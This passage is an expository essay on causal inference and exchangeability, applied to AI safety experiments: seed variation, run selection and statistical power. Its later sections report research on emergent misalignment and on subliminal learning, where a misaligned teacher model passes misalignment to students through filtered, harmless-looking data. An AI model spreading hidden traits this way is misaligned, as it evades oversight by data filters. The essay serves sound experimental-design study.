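The last row means that Dawid can't state strong ignorability, or ask how much aspirin would change one particular headache. He also can't express some averages, such as the mean of the ratio $Y(1)/Y(0)$. Suppose headaches last one hour or four hours, equally often, both with aspirin and without. If aspirin makes no difference to anyone, the mean ratio is 1. If it turns every short headache into a long one and every long one into a short one, the mean ratio is $\tfrac12(4 + \tfrac14)$, or about 2.1. Even a perfect randomised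 trial would give the same data in both cases. Dawid takes this as a reason to avoid such quantities, and the person deciding about aspirin doesn't need them.

A person who has taken aspirin might ask whether their headache would have gone away without it. In *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2024) accepts that potential outcomes seem unavoidable for such questions, which concern what would have happened in a past case if the facts had been different. But Dawid argues that most uses of potential outcomes today concern the effects of possible future actions, where they are unnecessary.

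That article is a reply to *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (Richardson and Robins, 2023). Richardson and Robins regard the 2021 account as a marked advance on Dawid's earlier versions because it includes the intended treatment. They prove that, after a small change, it has the same structure as their own "single-world intervention graphs". These are causal diagrams that split each treatment into the value that would arise naturally and the value that someone imposes. Dawid agrees that the two theories are essentially the same.

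Richardson and Robins also found that Dawid's extension to several treatments relied on the form of argument that the paper had warned against. The argument is sound if a decision about one treatment never limits the options for another. That condition can fail when a second treatment has to complete the first, such as removing the stitches from a particular operation. Dawid accepted the correction and added the missing assumption.

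### Can one do without the intended treatment?

The remaining dispute is about $Z^*$, which Dawid uses to argue for $Y \perp F \mid Z$ and then drops from the final model. Richardson and Robins would keep $Z^*$ and drop $Z$, and they say Dawid's final model cannot express two things.

The *effect of treatment on the treated* is the average effect among those who would choose the treatment. In the headache example it is $3.5 - 5 = -1.5$ hours, a larger reduction than the average effect of $-1$ hour, because people tend to take aspirin for the headaches it helps. A health authority considering whether to withdraw aspirin from sale would want this figure. The definition seems to need $Z^*$, since it refers to people who intend to take aspirin but don't get it.

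Dawid replies that one can define the effect without $Z^*$, as the average benefit, per person who takes it up, of making aspirin available where nobody had it before. The slides give a formula that contains only $Y$, $Z$ and $F$:

$$\frac{E[Y \mid F = \varnothing] - E[Y \mid F = 0]}{\Pr(Z = 1 \mid F = \varnothing)} = \frac{3.25 - 4}{0.5} = -1.5.$$

The 3.25 is the average duration when people choose for themselves whether to take aspirin. The formula works because making aspirin available changes nothing for those who don't take it, so the whole improvement occurs among those who do. Richardson and Robins therefore overstate this objection, although estimating the effect this way requires someone to withhold aspirin from a control group.

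They also object that $Y \perp F \mid Z$ can hold by accident or by fraud. In their example, the maker of a dietary supplement finds that regular users have lower cholesterol than other people. It hires a company to run a randomised trial and tells the company that further business depends on confirming this result. The company then alters the software that measures cholesterol until the trial agrees with the earlier study.

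Suppose the supplement has no effect, and half the population would take it by choice. High cholesterol affects 20% of these people and 40% of the rest. A trial with accurate reporting would find a rate of 30% in both arms. But the company programs the software to report a third of the high readings in the supplement arm as normal, and a seventh of the normal readings in the other arm as high. The trial then shows rates of 20% and 40%, the same as the earlier study, so $Y \perp F \mid Z$ holds. Recording $Z^*$, the choice each person would have made, would expose the problem. In the supplement arm, the rate of high readings would be 13% among people who would have taken the supplement anyway and 27% among the others, so ignorability fails.

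Dawid answers that $F$ stands for particular interventions, which the analyst has to describe. Someone about to go through the company's whole procedure, including the altered software, could correctly forecast their reading from the earlier study. For someone who wants to know whether the supplement would lower their actual cholesterol, $F$ stands for a different intervention, and the equation is false. This answer is sound, but the distinction is in the description of $F$, so a reader who sees only the equation can't tell the two situations apart.

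The proof of ignorability's consequence also works in reverse when there are only two treatments, some people intend each of them, and imposing a treatment doesn't alter what people had intended. Under these conditions, distributional consistency and $Y \perp F \mid Z$ together imply ignorability. The supplement trial can therefore violate ignorability only because it also violates consistency. Among people who would take the supplement by choice, 20% have high readings in the earlier study but 13% in the trial.

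Dawid also leaves $Z^*$ out of the final model because it has no meaning in some problems. For example, a medical device may detect a disease equally often in every hospital. In symbols, this is $Y \perp F \mid Z$, where $Y$ is the device's result, $Z$ is whether the patient has the disease, and $F$ is the hospital. Lindley and Novick made the same assumption when they applied a test's 80% detection rate to a patient from another city. Nobody assigned the disease, so there is no intended treatment for $Z^*$ to represent.

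## Symmetries that would let past records predict one's own actions

Under Dawid's condition $Y \perp F \mid Z$, an outcome depends on which treatment a unit got but not on how the unit came to get it. In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) ask what symmetry in a decision-maker's probabilities would justify a condition like this, much as de Finetti's symmetry justifies reasoning with an unknown failure rate.

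The paper's main example is an author who wants to sell as many books as possible and is choosing between romance and science fiction. In past records, romances sold better, even among authors with similar sales histories. Someone with a causal diagram might set the genre to "romance" and read off the expected sales. But the author can only decide to write a romance, and a lot happens between that decision and the day a bookseller files the finished book under romance. An experienced writer of science fiction might write a poor romance. Someone could even write what any reader would call science fiction and trick the bookseller's algorithm into classifying it as romance. In both cases, the sales of past romances may be a bad guide to how the new book will sell.

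### Decision models and identical responses

A *decision model* consists of a set of options and, for each option $a$, a probability distribution $\Pr_a$ over everything the decision-maker might observe. The options themselves have no probabilities, as in Dawid's framework. For example, the developer of the AI assistant might choose between adding the safety instruction to the next conversation and leaving it out. The records of past conversations have the same distribution under both options, but the next conversation may not.

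Each unit has an input and an outcome. Here the input is the treatment $Z_i$, though it could include covariates too. The units have *conditionally independent and identical responses* (CIIR) if there is an unknown response function $H$, giving the probability of each outcome for each input, such that

$$\Pr_a(Y_i = y \mid Z_i = z,\ H,\ \text{earlier records}) = H(y \mid z)$$

for every option and every unit, including the decision-maker's own next case. The same function then governs the past records and the new case, and the records are useful only for learning what that function is.

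For the conversations, $H$ consists of two failure rates, one with the instruction and one without. Model A, with its coin toss, satisfies the condition. Model B, in which the staff favored easy conversations and the instruction did nothing, violates it. Conversations with the instruction failed 20% of the time in the records, but would fail 30% of the time if the developer imposed it.

If CIIR held, the author would only need to know that deciding to write a romance makes the finished book more likely to count as one. They could then expect to sell more books by choosing romance, without knowing in detail what the decision would lead to.

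### The matching symmetry

Johnston and colleagues prove an analogue of de Finetti's theorem, which shows that responses are conditionally independent and identical exactly when the decision model has a symmetry they call *input-output contractibility*. The theorem requires at most countably many possible inputs, each recurring infinitely often. It also requires that, given $H$ and a unit's own input, the unit's outcome is independent of the other units' inputs. This requirement fails if people choose inputs in response to earlier outcomes, for example if a developer adds the instruction after every failure. Johnston and colleagues leave that case open.

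The symmetry combines two conditions, exchange commutativity and locality. *Exchange commutativity* concerns the order of the units. The simplest version would require that shuffling the input-outcome pairs never changes the probabilities of the outcomes given the inputs. Johnston and colleagues use a gambling machine to explain why this is too strict. One of its two arms always pays 100 dollars and the other pays nothing, and an observer considers each arm equally likely to be the one that pays. Two people play once each, and the observer sees which arm they pull but not what they win. The first player knows which arm pays and pulls it, and the second player guesses.

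If the first player pulls arm 0 and the second pulls arm 1, the player with arm 1 certainly wins nothing. If the players trade arms, the player with arm 1 certainly wins. The probability jumps from 0 to 1, although the machine pays both players by the same rule. This happens only because the first player's choice reveals which arm is good. Once the observer knows that, the order of the players no longer matters. Exchange commutativity therefore requires the symmetry only after conditioning on some variable $W$, which in this example is the identity of the good arm:

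$$\begin{aligned}
&\Pr_a(Y_j=y,\ Y_k=y' \mid W,\ Z_j=z,\ Z_k=z') \\
&\quad = \Pr_a(Y_k=y,\ Y_j=y' \mid W,\ Z_k=z,\ Z_j=z'),
\end{aligned}$$

with all other inputs unchanged, and similarly for larger reshufflings.

*Locality* means roughly that, given $W$, a unit's outcome doesn't depend on other units' inputs. Johnston and colleagues use inflation to show how it can fail. If a government gives one person 100 dollars, that person becomes 100 dollars richer, but if it gives everyone 100 dollars, prices rise and each person's real gain is smaller. Exchange commutativity still holds because it doesn't matter which person is which, but locality fails because each person's gain depends on everyone's payments.

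When both conditions hold for the same $W$, any two equally long lists of units with the same inputs have the same joint distribution of outcomes given $W$. One can drop units from the sequence and close the gaps without changing any probabilities, which is why the term is "contractible".

Between-group exchangeability involved imagining that two units had traded treatments. Input-output contractibility involves only reordering and dropping units. These operations had no causal content when all the units were past records, but they do here because the sequence includes the decision-maker's own next case. Exchanging that case with a past one means treating the decision-maker's action as another instance of what other people did.

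### Why one's own experiments would add nothing

Johnston and colleagues consider this symmetry unreasonable in most situations. They prove that CIIR implies

$$\begin{aligned}
&\Pr_a(Y_j = y \mid Z_j = z,\ \text{records in } A) \\
&\quad = \Pr_a(Y_k = y \mid Z_k = z,\ \text{records in } B)
\end{aligned}$$

for any two infinite sets of records $A$ and $B$ in which every input keeps recurring, where $j$ is not in $A$ and $k$ is not in $B$. Suppose the author eventually writes 1,000 books. Let $A$ contain an endless supply of other people's books, and let $B$ contain the same books plus 999 of the author's own. Under CIIR, both sets lead to the same forecast for the author's remaining book. With enough data on other people's books, the author would have to ignore everything they had learned from writing 999 of their own. Yet most people would expect an author's own past sales to be a better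 guide to that author's next book than a convenient collection of other people's sales.

The developer can use this result to check whether they really accept CIIR. Suppose that in an enormous set of past records, 20% of conversations with the instruction failed. The developer then adds the instruction to 10,000 randomly chosen new conversations, and 3,000 fail. Someone who fully accepted CIIR would attribute this to extraordinarily bad luck and keep forecasting 20%. A developer who would instead revise the forecast doesn't really accept CIIR.

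This argument counts against being certain of CIIR more than against using the records at all. A developer who is 90% sure that the staff's choices carry no information, and who expects 30% of conversations to fail if they do, would forecast a 21% failure rate before running the experiment, close to the 20% that CIIR implies. But unlike someone certain of CIIR, this developer would see a reason to run the experiment.

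### Is AI training an engineered system?

Johnston and colleagues allow an exception for systems that people have engineered to be regular. A light switch reliably turns on a light, and a function in code reliably returns the same result for the same input. They don't think book sales or human health are like this.

A training run executes code, so AI training largely falls under the exception if the input is the complete training recipe, including the order of the data and the random seed. Running the same recipe twice should give the same model, apart from small numerical differences that the hardware introduces. But recipes described in this much detail hardly ever repeat, so the records would contain no precedent for a new one.

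To learn from past runs, a developer has to describe the inputs more coarsely, such as "with refusal transcripts" or "without". The response is then much less regular. Anthropic's two sets of refusal transcripts, for example, had very different effects. The differences that the coarse description hides may also be related to who used the intervention and why, as with the author's skill at writing romances. CIIR is therefore most plausible when one developer makes a series of runs with a single recipe and changes only the seed and the intervention, and much less plausible when the records come from other developers' models.

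### Precedent

Standard causal models also assume identical responses, but only when the inputs include unobserved variables. Johnston points out in *Statistical Causal Modelling and Decision Theory* that this lets these models avoid the objection about one's own experiments, because the decision-maker can't tell which past cases had the same inputs as the new one.

Johnston and colleagues build their alternative on the same idea. Let $E_i$ stand for the unrecorded circumstances of unit $i$, and suppose that outcomes depend on the pair $(E_i, Z_i)$ in the same way in every case, past or new. This assumption is empty on its own, because an action might create circumstances that never occurred before. *Precedent* rules that out by requiring every combination of circumstances and input that the decision-maker's action could bring about to have positive frequency in the records.

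A perfect intervention in a causal diagram changes the input but leaves the distribution of the circumstances unchanged. Precedent is a weaker requirement, because it allows an action to make some circumstances more common and others rarer.

Model B satisfies precedent if $E$ is the difficulty of a conversation, since the staff added the instruction to some hard conversations and some easy ones. But precedent isn't enough to forecast the failure rate. If the developer adds the instruction to every conversation, the failure rate could be anything between the 10% for easy conversations and the 50% for hard ones, depending on the mix. And a developer who never recorded difficulty doesn't know these two rates either.

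### From precedent to a forecast

Johnston and colleagues' main theorem closes this gap with an observation and a further assumption. The observation is that, given the input $Z$, the outcome $Y$ is independent of a recorded variable $G$ that sorts the past cases into groups ($Y \perp G \mid Z$). In their example, $Z$ is body mass index, and the groups are people who seek help with their weight from dieticians, sports coaches, general practitioners or surgeons, or from nobody. The groups probably differ in their methods and in their reasons for wanting to lose weight. If people with the same index nevertheless die at the same rate in every group, then mortality, at least, seems to depend on the index a person reaches and not on the method.

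The same reasoning applies to the developer if several teams handle conversations. Let $q_g$ be the share of hard conversations among those to which team $g$ adds the instruction. In model B, that team's failure rate with the instruction is

$$0.5\,q_g + 0.1\,(1 - q_g) = 0.1 + 0.4\,q_g.$$

The failure rate is 20% for a team that favors easy conversations ($q_g = 25\%$) and 30% for a team that ignores difficulty ($q_g = 50\%$). The developer could infer from this gap that something besides the instruction affects the outcome.

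Suppose that all the teams have the same failure rate. Either difficulty makes no difference once a conversation has the instruction, so the 0.4 in the formula should be zero, or $q_g$ happens to be the same for every team. If half of each team's conversations are hard, and team $g$ adds the instruction to a fraction $r_g$ of the hard ones and $s_g$ of the easy ones, then $q_g = r_g/(r_g+s_g)$. The second explanation therefore requires every team to have exactly the same ratio $r_g/s_g$.

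The further assumption, *absolute continuity of conditionals*, rules out such coincidences. Suppose the developer knew how outcomes depend on circumstances, input and group, and how common each circumstance is in each group. They would still be unsure how often each group uses each input in each circumstance. The assumption is that this uncertainty has a probability density, even after the developer learns that $Y \perp G \mid Z$, so no exact value or exact relationship has positive probability.

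The theorem's proof generalises the argument about the teams. Given the observed independence, the groups' habits must satisfy a polynomial equation. The solutions of this equation have probability zero unless the hidden circumstances are irrelevant to the outcome given the input. The circumstances must therefore be irrelevant in the records and, by precedent, in the new case too. So the recorded pairs $(Z_i, Y_i)$, including the decision-maker's own, have conditionally independent and identical responses, and the developer could rely on the past failure rates after all.

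The assumption about coincidences is hard to justify if the groups' habits have a common source. Two teams that follow the same handbook, or let the same AI system decide, would have the same ratio $r_g/s_g$ without any coincidence, so their failure rates would agree regardless of how much difficulty matters.

Finite data can also only show approximate independence. If 20% of one team's 1,000 conversations with the instruction fail and 22% of another team's 1,000 do, the gap is only slightly larger than one standard error. Johnston and colleagues cite work showing that approximate independence often arises by accident in systems with many causal links.

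They worry most that the hidden circumstances may have had no influence on past inputs. Suppose every team tosses a coin to decide whether each conversation gets the instruction, and half of each team's conversations are hard. In model B, 30% of the conversations with the instruction fail in every team, so $Y \perp G \mid Z$ holds. But if the developer launches a product that attracts only hard conversations, the failure rate will be 50%. Precedent holds, since hard conversations with the instruction have occurred before. The assumption about coincidences fails, because the coin gives hard and easy conversations the same chance of getting the instruction. Random assignment makes the comparison between treated and untreated conversations sound, but it also prevents this method from detecting that difficulty matters.

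Johnston and colleagues suggest testing the method on data sets for which reliable experiments also exist. Until someone does, the theorem mainly helps a developer separate what they can check, the agreement between groups, from what they have to assume.

One can also state directly which parts of a system stay the same. In *Symmetries and Causality*, Rabel and Runge (2026) consider a company that wants to upgrade one of the three repeating steps in its production process. The company has records of the old process and separate tests of the new step. It can combine them if the two remaining steps will work as before and the new one will work as it did in the tests. Rabel and Runge treat both assumptions as symmetries between the data and the question, and derive from them which questions the data can answer. They don't try to discover the symmetries from data.

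### Independent causal mechanisms

Johnston and colleagues defend their assumption about coincidences with the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*, which says that the process that produces an effect from its causes neither influences nor carries information about the processes that produce the causes. For example, the staff's rule for adding the instruction is one mechanism, and the assistant's response to it is another. If the principle holds, we should not expect the staff's rule to have exactly the values needed to hide an effect of difficulty.

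Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, gave the principle a statistical form. Their theorem for two variables concerns an infinite exchangeable sequence of pairs $(Z_i, Y_i)$ with yes-or-no values. It adds the condition that, for every $n$,

$$(Y_1, \dots, Y_n) \perp Z_{n+1} \mid (Z_1, \dots, Z_n).$$

One of their examples is a hospital where patients' symptoms lead to doctors' diagnoses. For someone who wants to predict a patient's diagnosis and already knows that patient's symptoms, another patient's symptoms are no help. Under these two conditions, the joint probability has the form

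$$\begin{aligned}
&\Pr(z_1, y_1, \dots, z_n, y_n) \\
&\quad = \iint \prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i \mid z_i, \psi)\, p(z_i \mid \theta)\, d\mu(\theta)\, d\nu(\psi).
\end{aligned}$$

For the conversations, $\theta$ is the long-run share that gets the instruction, and $\psi$ consists of the failure rates with and without it. De Finetti's own theorem already supplies these frequencies. The extra condition makes $\theta$ independent of $\psi$, so learning how often the staff use the instruction doesn't help predict how often conversations fail with or without it. Brogueira and Figueiredo state the theorem as an equivalence, since every mixture of this form also satisfies both conditions.

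Guo and colleagues extend the theorem to any number of variables in a causal diagram, with an independent parameter for each mechanism. They use it to work out the direction of causation, which is impossible from i.i.d. records of two variables without further assumptions. Suppose two companies use the same assistant, and that the second adds the instruction more often:

| | Company 1 | Company 2 |
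|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the instruction | 50% | 80% |
| Failures with the instruction | 20% | 20% |
| Failures without it | 40% | 40% |
| Failures overall | 30% | 24% |
| Failures that had the instruction | 33% | 67% |
| Passes that had the instruction | 57% | 84% |

If the instruction affects failure, only the mechanism in the first row differs between the companies. If failure affected the instruction, the mechanisms would be those in the last three rows, and all three figures would have to change together. The principle therefore favors the first direction.

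Two companies are too few to establish such a pattern. Brogueira and Figueiredo note that nobody can test the extra condition within a single exchangeable sequence, because each variable in the sequence occurs only once. Testing it requires many separate sequences, which Guo and colleagues call environments. In their simulations with two variables, each environment supplied two records. They ran each simulation 100 times, and the method's accuracy rose to 100% as the number of environments increased from 100 to 4,000. For diagrams with three and four variables, they used 10,000 and 100,000 environments. These numbers are very large if each environment is a company or a training recipe.

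### Effects in exchangeable data

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Finetti*, turn from the direction of causation to the size of effects. They define an intervention on one unit as fixing its treatment and leaving every other mechanism alone. For two records and an intervention on the first,

$$\Pr(y_1, z_2, y_2 \mid do(z_1)) = \Pr(z_2)\, \Pr(y_1, y_2 \mid z_1, z_2).$$

This is a case of their *truncated factorisation*. In general, one writes the joint probability as a product with one factor per variable, where each factor is the probability of that variable's values in all the records given its causes. One then removes from the factors any values that somebody set. The usual formula for i.i.d. data would split the last factor into $\Pr(y_1 \mid z_1)\Pr(y_2 \mid z_2)$. This is generally wrong for exchangeable records, because both outcomes depend on the same unknown $\psi$.

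Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a *causal Pólya urn*. The urn has a left and a right compartment, each containing black and white balls. At each step, someone draws a ball from each compartment, and an observer learns only whether the left ball is black ($Z = 1$) and whether the two colours differ ($Y = 1$). The person drawing then returns each ball to its compartment and adds another of the same colour. The left compartment corresponds to $\theta$ and the right one to $\psi$.

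Suppose each compartment starts with one black ball and three white ones, and someone secretly swaps the left ball for a white one. The colours then differ if the right ball is black, which has probability 25%. But if each of the previous four draws produced two black balls, the right compartment holds five black balls and three white ones, and the same intervention makes the colours differ with probability 62.5%. The effect of an intervention on one unit thus depends on what the observer has seen of the others.

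The simulations in *Do Finetti* use the same structure. Each environment supplied two records, and its $\theta$ and $\psi$ came from the distribution of the long-run share of black balls in an urn with this starting mix. Suppose the left ball is white in both records. The colours agree in any one record with probability 75%, so the i.i.d. formula gives $0.75^2 = 56.25\%$ for agreement in both. The correct figure is $0.75 \cdot 0.8 = 60\%$, because agreement in one record is evidence that the right compartment is mostly white. Over 100 repetitions, the i.i.d. formula never reached the correct answers, even with the true diagram and unlimited data, while the new method's error fell nearly to zero.

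For a single record considered alone, both formulas reduce to $\Pr(y \mid do(z)) = \Pr(y \mid z)$ and give 75%. (The paper's appendix gives 25% because its calculation omits a normalising factor.) The new formula therefore improves forecasts for several units together, or for one unit given data on others, but it doesn't change the average effect.

### The confounder that the theorems leave out

The equation $\Pr(y \mid do(z)) = \Pr(y \mid z)$ is true only if treatment and outcome have no common cause. Guo and colleagues assume this by using "Markovian" models, in which no unmeasured confounder operates within a record, and they leave models with such confounders to future work. The 2022 paper makes the same assumption when it recovers causal diagrams, and states that exchangeable data don't separate the confounded structures any further. So neither paper derives the absence of confounding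 from exchangeability.

Model B shows that the assumption is necessary. Its records are i.i.d., so they satisfy both conditions of the causal de Finetti theorem, with $\theta$ and $\psi$ fixed at the observed frequencies. But a developer who reads the resulting formula causally will forecast a 20% failure rate for a policy of adding the instruction everywhere, when the correct rate is 30%.

Records from several environments can give some evidence on this point. The figures in the table of two companies would also fit if the instruction did nothing and the staff responded to an unrecorded sign of whether a conversation will fail. The share of conversations bound to fail would then have to drop from 30% to 24% just as the staff's two rates of using the instruction rose from 33% and 57% to 67% and 84%. Someone who believes that hidden mechanisms also vary independently should find this unlikely.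 That belief goes beyond exchangeability, because it concerns mechanisms that nobody recorded.

On the same belief, ordinary confounding should often be detectable. Suppose the staff follow model B's rule in every company, adding the instruction to 25% of hard conversations and 75% of easy ones, but the share of hard conversations varies. A company with 20% hard conversations uses the instruction 65% of the time, and 13% of the conversations that get it fail. A company with 80% hard conversations uses it 35% of the time, and 33% of those fail. How often a company uses the instruction therefore predicts the failure rate among conversations that get it, so the extra condition of the causal de Finetti theorem is false. Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, look for this kind of dependence as evidence against ignorability.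 If every company had the same mix of conversations and the same rule, there would be no such variation, and the confounding in model B would go undetected.

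## Training runs as exchangeable units

A developer who wants to know whether a safety intervention works could train eight models with one recipe, apply the intervention to four of them and give all eight the same test. The runs differ only in their random seeds, which are arbitrary numbers, so there seems to be no reason to expect more failures from one run than from another. That would make the runs exchangeable, and any difference between the treated and untreated models would be due to the intervention or to chance.

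This conclusion is sound if the developer assigns the intervention at random and no run influences another. It doesn't follow from exchangeability alone, as models A and B showed. The opening premise is also often false for real training runs.

### Do the runs differ only in their seeds?

A run's seed doesn't fully determine the resulting model, because the hardware introduces tiny numerical differences that can grow during training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* repeated the pretraining of a billion-weight model twice from the original seed, gave every copy the same safety training, and compared how often each one refused each jailbreak prompt. Models from the same seed differed nearly as much as models from different seeds, with refusal rates correlated at 0.84 and 0.81 respectively. The correlation was about 0.98 for two models built on the same pretraining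 run.

Such differences don't undermine the argument, because they arise by chance in treated and untreated runs alike, but systematic differences are more of a threat. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended a family of small language models to ten seeds at each of five sizes, or 50 pretraining runs. The release also included three models that were supposed to share the original model's data order but start from different weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examined the saved checkpoints and found that the new starting weights had been overwritten with the original ones by the first training step.

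Tang and colleagues then trained replacements, some with a newer version of the training software. The newer version turned out to lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, on a different schedule. A copy of the original model trained with it developed quite differently on the behaviour they were studying. Anyone who had used the published models as controls and trained the treated models with the newer software would have measured the combined effect of the schedule and the intervention, even though the written recipes would have looked identical. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining the controls in the same environment as the treated models.

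### Runs with a shared ancestor

Many experiments start from a finished base model and vary only the later training, which affects which runs are exchangeable. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* covers 150 models, with 25 data recipes, three pretraining runs per recipe, and two rounds of safety training per pretraining run. The six models of one recipe are not fully exchangeable, because two models with the same pretraining run tend to resemble each other. One can reorder the three pairs, or the two models within a pair, but not swap single models between pairs.

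The recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in how often models gave in to jailbreaks, the pretraining run for 32%, and the seed of the safety training for 19%. A single model's rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 percentage points. Averaging three models from separate pretraining runs reduced this error to 1.99 points. If all three came from one pretraining run, the reported shares imply an error of about

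$$3.44\sqrt{\tfrac{32}{51} + \tfrac{19}{51}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 3.0 \text{ points},$$

because all three would share the luck of that run. Eight fine-tuning runs of one base model can be exchangeable with each other, but they mainly provide evidence about that base model.

### Who decides which runs get the intervention

Suppose the developer draws four of the eight runs at random for the intervention. The runs' starting weights, data orders and hardware accidents are exchangeable, and the draw is independent of them all. These two assumptions guaranteed between-group exchangeability for conversations, so the treated and untreated runs are comparable too. Treating seeds 1 to 4 without a draw would probably also work if the developer knows of no connection between seed numbers and safety and trains both groups at the same time, on the same system.

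The argument fails if a team chooses runs after seeing how they are going. Two of the 50 runs in *PolyPythias* were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. Suppose that two of ten runs have such spikes and produce models that fail 45% of the time, while the other eight fail 25% of the time. A team that doesn't want to waste effort on damaged runs applies a useless intervention to five of the healthy ones. The treated models then fail at a rate of 25% and the untreated ones at

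$$\frac{3 \cdot 25\% + 2 \cdot 45\%}{5} = 33\%.$$

The ten runs were exchangeable before anyone looked at the training curves, but the team used those curves to choose which runs received the intervention. Recording the spikes as a covariate would allow a fair comparison among the healthy runs, but the team still could not estimate the intervention's effect on damaged runs from these data, because none of them received it.

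Choices made after treatment can do similar damage. If failure rates are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, a team that trains each treated model twice and keeps the safer one will make a useless intervention appear to lower the failure rate by 3.4 points on average.

The danger is greater when teams choose among models built with different recipes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Larger models tended to have more severe misalignment, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. A team that tried a countermeasure mainly on small models could easily mistake their milder misalignment for an effect of the countermeasure.

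### When runs train on one another's output

Random assignment doesn't prevent one run from influencing another. Developers often use *distillation*, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to that trait, and called this *subliminal learning*.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design and repeat part of it. The researchers give a teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes anything that refers to the trait. A student that starts from the same underlying model trains on the remaining lists. A control student trains on lists from a model without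 the trait. Finally, both students answer neutral questions, such as which animal they like best. Cloud and colleagues found that the student tends to adopt the teacher's preference, and that misalignment can spread in this way too.

The reproduction used five training seeds per trait and confirmed the central finding, but the effect varied widely. In an extension to politicians, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect for any trait. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also reports that a misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment through harmless-looking data that the researchers had filtered.

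Transfer is usually much stronger when the teacher and student models share an ancestor. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, compared with only a few percent for a Llama student. Tang and colleagues found some transfer even between models with different starting weights, data and architectures, so separate ancestry reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The effect can also be sensitive to the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that it disappeared when they updated all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did obtain it with full updates, but they used a different optimisation method.

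Runs in a safety-training experiment often share a base model, which is when transfer between models is most likely. Suppose an intervention lowers the failure rate from 30% to 20%, but the untreated models train partly on text from treated ones and get 40% of the benefit. The untreated models then fail at a rate of 26%, so the measured effect is 6 points instead of 10. This violates both the assumption of no interference and Dawid's weaker version of it, since learning that other runs were treated changes the forecast for any given run.

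Shared data cause a separate problem even if no model trains on another's output. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiments, all five students of a given trait trained on the same 10,000 examples. Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the data mattered much more than the training seed. If all four treated runs in a safety experiment use one batch of generated transcripts, their average outcome reflects $\tau + d$, where $\tau$ is the average effect of transcripts written to this specification and $d$ is the batch's chance deviation from that average. Adding treated runs on the same batch doesn't reduce $d$. To separate $\tau$ from $d$, a developer has to generate several batches.

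### How much safety behaviour varies between seeds

One treated run and one untreated run would be enough to measure an effect if runs of the same recipe hardly varied. General ability is often fairly stable across runs. Van der Wal and colleagues found similar accuracy across seeds at each model size, apart from the two outliers. But models from different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

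Safety measurements can vary much more. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models on two harmless data sets, with five seeds for each combination, and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Every combination still made the models less safe, so the direction of the effect was clear even where its size was not. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three safety recipes. The rate of harmful answers differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds, but the rate of refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8 points.

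An effect can appear with one seed and not with another. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds each. Two models showed emergent misalignment with both seeds, and three showed it with only one. In all five, the second seed produced the larger effect. If the seed number were unrelated to the size of the effect, the same seed would produce the larger effect in all five models only one time in 16. This may be a coincidence, but a shared seed could also have put the training examples in the same order for every model. Using the same seeds in the treated and untreated groups guards against mistaking a seed effect for a treatment effect.

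In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of faithful reasoning, three runs with one training objective scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and three with another scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The second objective's average is 0.056 higher, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.054, so three runs of each were too few to tell the objectives apart.

The spread across seeds can also be small. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compares two ways of labelling training data, using five seeds for both. On a benchmark of 1,319 prompts, refusal rates differed by 5.11 points on average, and the standard deviation of the five differences was only 0.34 points, giving a 95% interval of 5.11 ± 0.42 points. Seed variation therefore differs between safety experiments, so a developer needs repeated runs of the recipe in question.

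### Counting runs instead of prompts

Suppose each of the eight models answers 10,000 test prompts. The four treated models fail on 20% of them on average and the four untreated ones on 30%, and within each group the models' failure rates have a standard deviation of 6 points. With the run as the unit, the standard error of the 10-point difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{6^2}{4} + \frac{6^2}{4}} \approx 4.2 \text{ points}.$$

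Because the developer has to estimate the spread from only eight models, the 95% interval extends 2.45 standard errors each way, from a reduction of 20.4 points to an increase of 0.4. The interval just includes zero, so the experiment provides some evidence of a reduction but doesn't rule out that the intervention has no effect.

Someone who treated the 40,000 answers in each group as independent would instead calculate

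$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \cdot 0.8}{40{,}000} + \frac{0.3 \cdot 0.7}{40{,}000}} \approx 0.3 \text{ points}$$

and report a reduction of between 9.4 and 10.6 points. This is wrong because answers from one model share that model's failure rate. In de Finetti's terms, there are two layers. The answers of model $i$ are exchangeable and have a long-run failure rate $\theta_i$, and the rates $\theta_i$ are themselves exchangeable within each group. Unlimited prompts would reveal every $\theta_i$ exactly, but the developer would still have only four numbers per group. For estimating the effect, 40,000 answers from four models are worth about 200 independent ones.

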